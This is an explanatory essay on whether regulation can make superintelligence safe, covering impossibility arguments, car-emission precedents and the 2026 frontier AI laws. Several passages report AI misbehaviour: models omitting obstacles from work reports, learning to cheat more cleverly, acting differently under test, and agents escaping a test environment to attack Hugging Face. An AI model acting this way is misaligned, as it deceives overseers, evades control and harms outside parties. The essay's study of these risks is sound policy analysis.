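# Can government regulation make superintelligence safe?

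## What is being asked, and the terms needed

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some AI companies say they are trying to build one, and nobody has yet shown how people could keep such a system under control. Governments have begun to pass many laws on AI, but researchers, company employees and campaigners give opposite answers on whether regulation could make superintelligence safe. Some of them disagree about engineering and politics. But a good part of the disagreement arises because "regulation" covers rules that act on the danger in different ways, and people who answer yes often have different rules in mind from people who answer no.

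### The basic terms

A *superintelligence* would be as far ahead of every human in programming, biology, strategy and persuasion as a pocket calculator is in arithmetic alone. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies whether people can control AI, defined it more strictly in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*) as a system superior to all humans in all domains. The looser definition is enough here, since a system could get beyond human control without being better than people at everything. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) originally meant a system that can do whatever a person can do, but Yampolskiy remarks that people have started to use the term to mean superintelligence.

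*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody is checking. Suppose a company asks an AI system to repair its billing software. The system fixes most of it, cannot fix one part, and reports that the job is finished. It was able to notice the failure, but it did not do what the company intended. Something like this already happens in a mild form. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI's tests showed that its two GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, both left out obstacles more often when reporting on their work.

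The definition of alignment leaves open whose intentions count. Yampolskiy points out that "what we want" might mean what the creator, the owner or humanity wants, and people disagree about much of what humanity should want. In the narrow sense used here, a system could be perfectly aligned with a developer who means harm. So governments would still have a role even if the technical problem were completely solved.

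*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. OpenAI has built a central system called Control Room, which monitors its models' tasks and can halt them. Control would be lost if an operator ordered a halt and the model carried on, perhaps because it had disabled the mechanism or copied itself to computers that the company does not own. Alignment and control can partly substitute for each other, because people can switch off a misaligned system if it is weak, and an aligned system would accept the order to stop. The worry about superintelligence is that it could be both misaligned and too capable to restrain.

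*Regulation* here means binding rules backed by a public authority that can check compliance and punish breaches. For example, a company may not sell a new medicine until a public agency has accepted its evidence that the medicine is safe. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, also have their own rules. OpenAI sorts its models by danger under its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic has a comparable Responsible Scaling Policy. These policies may do a lot of good, but they are not regulation in this sense, because each company wrote its own policy and can change it.

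Most AI legislation has little to do with superintelligence, so a politician may be right that the state has regulated AI even if none of its laws bear on superintelligence. In *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), Curl and Rozenshtein report that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and enacted almost 150. The subjects range from faked pornography to biased hiring software. They sort the harms that such laws address into six categories (disinformation, bias, privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm). Loss of control does not have its own category.

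### Three things a rule might achieve

A rule aimed at superintelligence might do one of three jobs:

- bring a safe technology into existence;
- make every developer use a safe technology that already exists;
- stop anyone from building an unsafe one.

"Can regulation solve it?" has a different answer for each.

One job regulation could be given is to bring a safe technology into existence. A legislature could order developers to have a reliable method of controlling superintelligence by 2030, but the order would not supply the method. Whether developers had one by then would depend on whether such a method exists and whether legal pressure helps researchers find it. Governments can improve the odds, for example by paying for research or making progress on safety a condition of doing business. So regulation can perhaps bring about a safe technology indirectly, but nobody can promise that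 it will.

Making everyone use a safe technology is much more ordinary work for a government. Carmakers knew how to fit seat belts before the law made them put belts in every car. Similarly, Curl and Rozenshtein describe California's AI Transparency Act, which requires developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) to build in digital watermarking, so that people can trace where a picture or recording came from. Engineers had already invented watermarking, so the legislature only had to require its use. Here the answer is close to yes, provided that inspectors can tell who has complied, but there is not yet a technology for making superintelligence safe that a law could require.

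This job is still easy to underrate. A technical solution to alignment protects the public only if everyone who could build a superintelligence adopts it, and getting everyone to adopt something is a job for the law. If one company solved alignment tomorrow, its own system would be safe, but another company could still build a dangerous one out of haste or to save money. The first company's success would not prevent that unless people used the aligned system to police everyone else, which would give an alarming amount of power to a machine or its owner.

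Stopping an unsafe technology is different again, because lawmakers do not need to know how to make it safe. Some US cities, for example, did not have to improve facial recognition software before forbidding their own agencies to use it. The best-known proposal to stop superintelligence is an October 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met, and AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatories.

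For a prohibition to work, lawmakers must define what is forbidden in terms an inspector can measure, someone must be able to detect violations, and the rule must apply in other countries. Yampolskiy doubts that a prohibition can last. Training a leading model in 2024 took money and people on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but he says "regulation will not help" if a desktop computer could one day do it. A prohibition could therefore work in principle, as long as building a superintelligence requires something a government can detect.

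How much each job matters depends on whether alignment is merely unsolved or unsolvable, which no legislature can settle. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence indefinitely is impossible, like perpetual motion. Lex Fridman, who interviewed him, thinks it looks like an engineering problem, and that humanity has a record of getting itself out of trouble. If Fridman is right, a safe method will probably arrive, and the law's main task is to make sure everybody uses it. If Yampolskiy is right, no such method will ever exist, and only a prohibition can help in the long run.

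Yampolskiy himself suggests a rule that fits both cases. Developers would pause until they could demonstrate certain abilities, such as explaining how a system works and predicting what it will do. If this turned out to be impossible, the pause would become permanent. Under this rule, lawmakers would not need to decide beforehand who is right about the engineering. They would still need a way to judge whether a developer had met the conditions, which is itself a technical problem.

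### The claims in dispute

Three claims come up again and again in arguments about regulating superintelligence.

One view is that *regulation cannot solve a technical problem*. Yampolskiy, for example, argues that nobody has a working safety mechanism for superintelligence, or even a prototype, and that passing a law does not produce one.

Another is that *regulation mainly serves companies or reassures voters*. People on both the left and the right suspected this long before AI. The free-market economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The historian Gabriel Kolko, writing from the left, argued in 1963 that big business had wanted much of the federal regulation that Americans remember as a defeat for it. With AI, the worry is that large developers will get rules that they can afford to follow but smaller rivals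 cannot (regulatory capture), or that governments will pass laws that look like action but change little of what developers do (symbolic regulation, or "safety theater" to its critics).

The last claim is that *developers need regulation in order to coordinate*. Competition can become a race in which each developer takes fewer precautions because it expects its rivals to do the same. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter along these lines, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

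These three claims are mostly about different things, so all of them could be true, although people often argue as though only one could be. The claim about technical problems concerns creating a safe technology. The claim about coordination concerns spreading a safe technology or stopping an unsafe one. The claim about companies and voters concerns which laws legislatures actually pass, rather than which laws could be drafted.

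Yampolskiy comes close to holding all three views. He blames the race on a prisoners' dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all of them end up worse off. A company that is 1% better than its rival captures more of the profits, so companies have a reason to take the risk. He calls legal limits on the size of models largely "safety theater", because the terms are vague and nobody can meaningfully monitor a training run in progress. He still strongly supports all of that regulation, because red tape slows development and moves money "away from compute towards lawyers". These positions are consistent, since he expects no law to make superintelligence safe but thinks even a clumsy one could delay it.

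### Each side waits for the other

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for many years, now argues for government action to prevent an AI catastrophe. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It (August 2025), MIRI describes policymakers and people in the AI industry who expect the other group to manage the risk. On visits to Washington, its staff often met policymakers who thought that the AI companies had their systems under control, while people in the industry regularly told them that regulation would fix the problem. MIRI cites Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk "pretty high" but took comfort in the idea that humanity would rally as the risk grew.

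MIRI finds the same assumption in talk of "winning the race" to advanced AI. A country gains nothing by being first to build a superintelligence it cannot control, so anyone who wants to win is assuming that engineers will have solved alignment by then. MIRI allows for a kinder explanation, that many politicians are picturing a race to better chatbots. An AI policy adviser told MIRI in June 2025 that Congress, with some important exceptions, did not seem to believe the companies when they said they were working on superintelligence.

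This testimony comes from one campaigning organisation and covers only the meetings it happened to have, so we cannot tell from it how common the attitude is. It is also dated, because officials have since done more than wait for engineers. Fortune reports that in 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another after officials examined its capabilities. Still, the pattern persists. The employees who signed the July letter were asking government for tools that their industry lacks, while the Trump administration was encouraging AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

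If MIRI is even partly right, the gap is easy to miss, because policymakers and engineers can each assume the other group is dealing with it. Policymakers are counting on engineers to produce a safe technology, and engineers are counting on policymakers to hold back an unsafe one.

### How near the matter is

The developers' own statements suggest that there may not be much time for this. Their main concern is AI that does AI research. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic described an AI system that could design and develop its own successor without human help. It warned that this might raise the risk of people losing control, but added, "We are not there yet." Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes the company telling prospective investors in the autumn that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. On 17 November OpenAI published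 its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its new models. Infobae reports that one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, is OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach the company's "High" threshold for helping to improve AI systems.

An outside assessment from the same month supports the same conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in response to METR's findings that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". Readers cannot check much of the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of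 the evidence that the researchers found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Faster research with AI's help is also still some way from AI building its successor alone. *Iron Makes Iron*, written in a personal capacity by an OpenAI employee, finds ample evidence of faster research but almost none of AI building its successor alone.

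## Whether a law can require a solution nobody has

The shortest argument against regulating superintelligence is that the danger is a technical problem, and legislatures do not solve technical problems. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. A superintelligence is safe only if people have a reliable method of controlling it.
2. No such method exists.
3. A law can command only what somebody is able to do.
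4. Therefore no law can make superintelligence safe.

The premises do not support so broad a conclusion. "No such method exists" describes the present, but the conclusion covers every law that anyone might ever pass. To close that gap, a critic has to add either that a method is impossible or that laws cannot help anyone find one. "Make superintelligence safe" is also ambiguous, since it could mean making the machine safe or keeping people safe from it. A law that stopped everyone from building a superintelligence would keep people safe without making the machine itself safe. So even if all three premises are true, they only count against laws that let developers build a superintelligence on condition that they can control it.

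### Yampolskiy's version

Roman Yampolskiy, who has worked on AI safety for about fifteen years, makes the argument more bluntly than most. In his 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he made two complaints about regulation that are easy to confuse.

One concerns enforcement, and it lies behind his phrase "safety theater". He pointed to the vague terms, the unmonitored training runs, and tests that reveal only part of what a model can do. These are faults in particular rules, and lawmakers could repair some of them by defining their terms and paying for inspectors and research on monitoring.

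His other complaint, that passing a law does not supply the missing safety mechanism, would survive any amount of redrafting.

By 2026 he wanted much more than the red tape he had welcomed in 2024. In an interview recorded on 1 September for The Great Simplification, a podcast about the future of civilisation, he said that "a pause is not enough" and called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because he already expected that developers would never meet the conditions for ending the pause he first proposed. He would still allow narrow systems, such as one that only predicts how proteins fold, and he thinks these could supply the economic and scientific benefits that people hope for from superintelligence.

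He objects specifically to rules that let developers build a superintelligence as long as they are careful. His call for a ban suggests he thinks the law can be useful. A ban avoids the technical problem because, as he puts it, "not doing things is very easy". That is true of one person, but getting every company and government not to build superintelligence is a hard political problem.

### Whether safety needs a method of control

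Yampolskiy's own proposal shows that people could be safe without a way to control superintelligence if nobody builds it. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists more options. His definition of solving the problem includes being able to safely use the main abilities of superintelligent agents. But people might instead get the benefits of superintelligence without building such agents, or give up some of the benefits for safety. He thinks all of these options should be considered.

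*What is it to solve the alignment problem* points out that humanity is currently "avoiding" the problem because nobody has built a superintelligent agent yet. This can last only if something prevents people from ever building one. Otherwise, they will eventually either handle the problem or fail to. A ban therefore removes the need for a way to control superintelligence only while the ban holds.

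The nonprofit MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, but it also thinks that "a sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert the catastrophe (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025, *The Problem*). These views are consistent because the policy MIRI has in mind does not require a method for making superintelligence safe, which nobody has yet.

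A method of control might also be insufficient. Gerrit Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems need not behave as an aligned group. He describes an experiment on models trained by their developer to follow Claude's constitution, the written principles behind Anthropic's Claude models. Models working together as an organisation achieved business goals more effectively than single models did, but their solutions did worse on the ethical principles. Großmann concedes that no study of this kind starts with perfectly aligned agents, so the evidence is only suggestive. If he is right, regulators would still have plenty to do even with a technical solution.

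### Whether any method exists

Some of the people best placed to know agree with Yampolskiy on this premise. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the industry of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger did not doubt the company's efforts, but he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (Singh, 2026). He said the company was not clearly on track to solve it, and he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, added that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones.

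The admission carries weight because Hubinger's job is to find such a plan, and because he is not generally pessimistic about today's systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written as evhub (2025), he had called most current language models "pretty well aligned" while remaining very worried about future ones.

These two opinions are compatible, given how alignment works now. Developers have people or other models judge examples of a model's behaviour, then train the model towards the behaviour these judges prefer. This works tolerably as long as the judges can tell good behaviour from bad. But if a superintelligence designed a new drug factory, the judges might have no idea whether the design was safe, and training would reward whatever looked good to them.

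Something similar already happens. When developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, according to Rob Wiblin's introduction to lectures by Paul Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Wiblin adds that no available fix can yet be counted on to work. Christiano helped to invent this kind of training and now leads the Alignment Research Center, which is looking for a backup in case today's methods fail.

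But Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not *yet* have a plan, and developers hope that AI will help them find one. On the British interview show Triggernometry (2026), Yampolskiy was asked what OpenAI's Sam Altman would say to him. He answered, "We'll figure it out. We have AI helping us do research now." This is an opponent's paraphrase, but it matches what the companies have done. The French safety centre CeSIA recounts that OpenAI once had a "Superalignment" plan to speed up alignment research with AI. Anthropic already uses AI to automate some of its alignment research, according to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*.

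Yampolskiy calls this a catch-22. To trust an AI's verdict that a new system is safe, people would first need to know that the AI giving the verdict was safe, which would take yet another verifier. He has a point if the helper must be as capable as the system it checks, but that is not always necessary. A modest AI system might suggest a method that human researchers could check themselves, and checking an idea is often easier than coming up with it. Nobody knows whether that is true of alignment, and legislators cannot ensure that the research will succeed by assuming it will.

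### What the impossibility results prove

If a method of control is impossible, rather than just undiscovered, neither research nor legal pressure will produce one. Yampolskiy at first assumed that control was possible. In 2011 he proposed that engineers use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Almost a decade later, he concluded that control was impossible.

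He thinks developers may do a good job of making any particular generation of models safe, but he calls a "perpetual safety machine" impossible. That would be a method of control that never fails, however capable the system becomes and whoever attacks or alters it. The standard is so high because humanity, unlike a stolen credit card number, can't be replaced.

Part of his argument is that verification might make a system 99.9% reliable, and more effort would bring it closer to 100%, but never all the way. A system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years makes about 3 × 10¹⁸ of them. Even if it got only one in a billion billion wrong, it would make about three mistakes.

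This calculation shows that there will be mistakes, but not that one of them will be fatal. Fridman objected that doing something unintended is a long way from destroying civilisation. Yampolskiy replied that the damage a system can do grows with its capability, which is plausible. But his argument also requires that no other safeguard would catch the mistake in time.

The word "indefinitely" also matters. If the risk of a fatal failure is 1% every year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and it approaches zero over longer periods. But if the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total risk over all future time is less than 2%. So the disagreement is about whether the yearly risk would fall, which no theorem settles. Yampolskiy expects it to rise as systems become more capable. Someone who expects safety research to mature, or aligned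 systems to help guard against new ones, could reasonably think it would fall.

Großmann surveys many theorems about related questions. One of the best known, by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), shows that no perfect harm detector can exist. Such a detector would correctly determine, for any program, whether running it would harm people. For any calculation, someone could write a program that carries it out and then does something harmful if the calculation ever finishes. Applying the detector to this program would reveal whether the calculation finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every calculation.

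The theorem concerns a checker that must judge every possible program. A checker could still judge some programs correctly, such as a clearly harmless one that prints "hello" and stops. An inspector could therefore refuse every system that nobody had proved safe, even though some of them would be safe. Building inspectors do much the same when they reject a structure whose strength the engineers cannot calculate.

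It is unclear whether any superintelligence would be simple enough to pass. Yampolskiy thinks not, because a system that keeps learning and rewriting its own code can change after an inspection. He may well be right, but this is a judgement about future systems that does not follow from the theorem. Großmann likewise says that such worst-case results do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify. Yampolskiy told Fridman that he and his co-authors had surveyed about 50 impossibility results, which "may or may not be relevant" to the problem.

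Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes further and claims to prove that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. One of his results is that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible systems, which means that a system picked at random would almost certainly be unsafe. But something with measure zero can still be easy to find on purpose. Whole numbers have measure zero among all numbers, and anyone who wants one can simply choose it. Training doesn't pick systems at random either. The result would matter if training could not be directed toward safe systems, but that needs a separate argument. Yao also counts a system as perfectly safe only if it does no harm on any possible input, a standard that no car or kitchen knife would meet.

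Yao has an answer to the complaint that he demands perfection. Risk analysts often assume that the more people an accident would kill, the less often society will tolerate it. In the simplest version, an accident's frequency multiplied by its death toll must stay below some constant. If society would accept an accident that kills 100 people once every ten years, it should accept one that kills eight billion only once every 800 million years. Yao concludes that the acceptable error rate approaches zero as systems become more powerful. Strictly, that would be true only if the possible damage could grow without limit, and the world's population is finite. But his practical point stands, because nobody knows how to show that a new kind of machine would cause such an accident no more than once in 800 million years.

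Together, these results count against a law that would let a developer proceed once it had a certificate that its system could never do harm. Regulators seldom demand such a certificate, because they usually accept a small risk. Some proposals seek a weaker guarantee. One of them, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Großmann discusses as a counterpoint, would combine a model of the world, a written specification of what counts as safe and a program that checks the system against both. The guarantee would hold only if the model of the world and the specification were good enough, and Großmann doubts that they would be in open and changing conditions.

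Yao ends with three options: limit capability, accept a risk that nobody can eliminate, or invent a kind of safety that does not depend on today's verification. Even if he is right about everything, legislators can still limit capability by law without any new mathematics.

### Two laws that demanded a missing technology

Laws have sometimes required what nobody yet knew how to do. A technology-forcing rule sets a standard that no existing technology meets, so that industry has to invent technology that does. The American car industry has been subject to two famous rules of this kind, one of which worked much better than the other.

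In 1970 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to reduce smog. By the 1975 model year, new cars had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel than 1970 models. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. No carmaker had a production car this clean, and the companies said they could not meet the deadline. Congress set a fine of up to $10,000 for each car that broke the rules, which was more than most new cars then cost. It also let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grant one extra year if the companies had tried in good faith and the technology was still not available.

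The companies soon asked for the extra year. The EPA refused in 1972, a federal court ordered it to reconsider, and in 1973 it granted the extension. But it set interim standards that were still demanding, especially in California, and most new American cars of the 1975 model year had a catalytic converter. This is a canister in the exhaust system in which metals such as platinum help turn carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins the metals, so the EPA also required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel.

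Congress postponed the full standards again in 1974 and 1977. The standards for unburnt fuel and carbon monoxide took effect in 1980 and 1981, but Congress relaxed the one for nitrogen oxides, and cars did not have to meet the original figure until the 1990s. Lawmakers got most of the technology they wanted in about ten years instead of five, which was still a success given that the industry had called the task impossible. Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing Technology-Forcing Policies*, stress that the outcome depended heavily on whether carmakers believed the EPA would enforce the standards.

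In 1990 California's Air Resources Board ordered the largest carmakers to make 2% of the cars they offered for sale in the state emission-free by 1998, 5% by 2001 and 10% by 2003, which in practice meant electric cars. General Motors had shown a promising electric prototype that January, but batteries were heavy and expensive and had short range. In 1995 a panel of experts told the board that better batteries would not be ready in time. The board dropped the quotas for the years before 2003 in 1996. It later let companies earn much of their credit with hybrids and very clean petrol cars, and General Motors took back its electric cars and crushed most of them.

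California kept the mandate and tightened it again once better batteries arrived. The mandate probably helped, since it kept some research going and later gave Tesla income from selling credits to other carmakers. But the lithium-ion batteries that made electric cars practical owed much to laptops and mobile phones, and the board could not ensure that a good battery would exist by 1998 by ordering companies to sell electric cars.

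### Why superintelligence is a harder case

The two car laws had similar ambitions but different results, mostly because one of the missing technologies was much closer to ready than the other. The French engineer Eugene Houdry had patented a catalytic converter for cars in the 1950s, and the main obstacle was leaded petrol, which the government could remove. By 1973 Honda also had an engine that met the 1975 standards without a converter. The law was therefore pushing the industry toward solutions that engineers already knew about. In 1990 engineers knew what electric cars needed, but the batteries were further off than the board had hoped.

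Alignment looks like a harder problem than the electric car battery. Electric cars had existed since the nineteenth century and needed only to improve, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence, let alone a controlled one. Researchers have possible approaches, including AI-assisted research and the guarantees that Großmann discusses, but they disagree about which would work. Yampolskiy adds that money does not buy safety the way it buys capability. A company with ten times the computing power gets a better model, he says, but MIRI would not produce ten times the safety with ten times the budget. If he is right, a law that forced companies to spend more on alignment would help less than the Clean Air Act did.

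Both car laws also set a standard that an inspector could measure, by running a car on rollers and weighing what came out of the exhaust. Congress could therefore require a result without specifying a method, and Honda could comply with an engine that Congress had never heard of. No comparable measurement exists for control of a superintelligence, partly because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Großmann adds that people can redescribe almost any bad outcome as "unintended" afterwards, so regulators would have to define in advance what a system was supposed to do.

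If lawmakers have no measurable result to require, they will be tempted to require a specific method instead. This could do harm if the method does not work, because companies would spend their safety budgets complying with it and researchers might neglect better ideas.

Engineers also need to be able to learn from failed attempts. Carmakers could build many bad catalytic converters and learn from each one, and the worst result was another year of smog. If Yampolskiy is right that there is no second chance with superintelligence, its developers could not learn this way. He says even testing may come too late, because a sufficiently capable system could escape during the test.

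Not everyone accepts this. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* considers the hopeful case, in which AI improves slowly enough for people to test alignment methods on weaker systems and the lessons carry over to stronger ones. Researchers already do some of this with "model organisms", which Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes as toy environments for studying misalignment in real models. Other lessons have been unplanned. In July 2026, in a serious failure that killed no one, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Großmann, some of the agents noted that the attack went beyond what their developers intended and carried on anyway.

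At today's level of capability, people can survive AI failures and learn from them. The disagreement is over whether those lessons will still apply to a system that can defeat the people studying it. If they do, legal pressure could help solve alignment through several rounds of trial and error, much as it did with exhaust fumes. If they don't, developers will have to get the first dangerous system right without having practised on anything like it.

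A $10,000 fine frightened carmakers because they expected to still be in business when it was due, but if a developer lost control of a superintelligence, there might be no court left to collect a fine. Penalties therefore have to apply earlier, while the developer is still preparing to build. One bill before the US Senate in 2026 would partly do this. As Common Dreams describes it, developers of the most powerful models would have a legal duty to design them to prevent catastrophic outcomes, and the government could block the release of unsafe ones. But a system that is dangerous during training or testing would already exist by the time officials considered its release.

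The threat also has to be believable. In 1975, everybody knew that no American government would shut down the car industry. When companies missed their deadlines under the car laws, officials postponed them, and people kept driving dirtier cars in the meantime. That was tolerable for exhaust fumes, but a similar one-year extension for superintelligence would give companies another year in which they could build the system without knowing how to control it.

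Congress let carmakers keep selling their existing cars while they looked for a way to cut emissions. To be safe, a technology-forcing law for superintelligence would have to do the reverse and forbid building it until someone had found a way to control it. A developer that missed the deadline would then have to wait, rather than go ahead and put the public at risk. Companies that want to build a superintelligence would have a strong commercial reason to work on control, much as carmakers had a reason to work on catalytic converters, but if they never succeeded, the law would amount to a permanent ban.

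## What the frontier AI laws of 2026 oblige developers to do

The main laws on frontier AI, passed by the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, mostly require developers to write down how they manage the danger from their models, publish much of what they write, and tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong. This information can save lives, as accident reports do in aviation, but only if somebody acts on it. None of the laws forbids companies from building a superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it.

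### Three state laws from one template

California passed the first of these laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 borrow most of its wording. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will run their most advanced models in those states as well as everywhere else.

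All three laws concern "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires each large developer to publish a *frontier AI framework*. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what precautions it then takes, and how it stops anyone from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are needed to run a copy). It must also cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must follow its framework.

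The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
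- by evading the control of its developer or user.

So loss of control, which most AI legislation leaves out, does appear in these laws.

Developers must also publish a *transparency report* whenever they release a new frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. About every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessments they have made of the risks from internal use. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the law and AI research institute LawAI, points out that this requirement has a weakness, because a developer that assesses its internal risks less thoroughly has less to tell the state.

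Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports required by the two laws as identical. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It goes further than California's by shortening the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, raising the maximum penalty for repeat violations, and creating an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules.

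According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 for the bill in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later.

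The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets fairly strict rules for these audits. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must see unredacted documents, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

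But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, not whether the model is safe. Suppose a company's framework promises ten tests before each release and the company runs only six. A good auditor would catch this. If the framework had promised only six, the company would pass, even if every expert thought ten were necessary.

Two other California measures concern those who certify or audit AI. In the versions that legislators debated in 2025, SB 813 provided for state-approved private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 provided for a public register of AI auditors. Neither version made alignment a condition of training.

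### Whether federal law could replace them

Congress could override, or preempt, the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress had not passed a frontier AI law when Illinois acted in July 2026.

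Each of the three states can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits.

### The European law

The EU AI Act covers more models than the state laws, and its fines can be much larger. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Developers of these models must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine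 developers for breaches since August 2026.

The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI has signed it. The Code's Safety and Security chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

For each risk, a signatory must decide in advance how much it would accept. It must then estimate the actual risk, leave a margin for error, and proceed only if the result is within that limit. This applies to development as well as release. If a signatory concluded halfway through training that its model was too likely to escape human control, it would have to make the model safer or stop.

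This is the closest any of the main laws comes to making alignment a condition of training. It still falls far short, because each signatory chooses how much risk is acceptable, and a developer can decline to sign the Code and show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The European Commission has powers that no American state has under these laws. It can demand documents and examine a model. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while the maximum for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million.

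| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty | If a developer cannot show that its model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026) | Those placing models with systemic risk on the EU market, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure models, report serious incidents | The Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can order changes or take the model off the EU market. Signatories of the Code have promised not to proceed |
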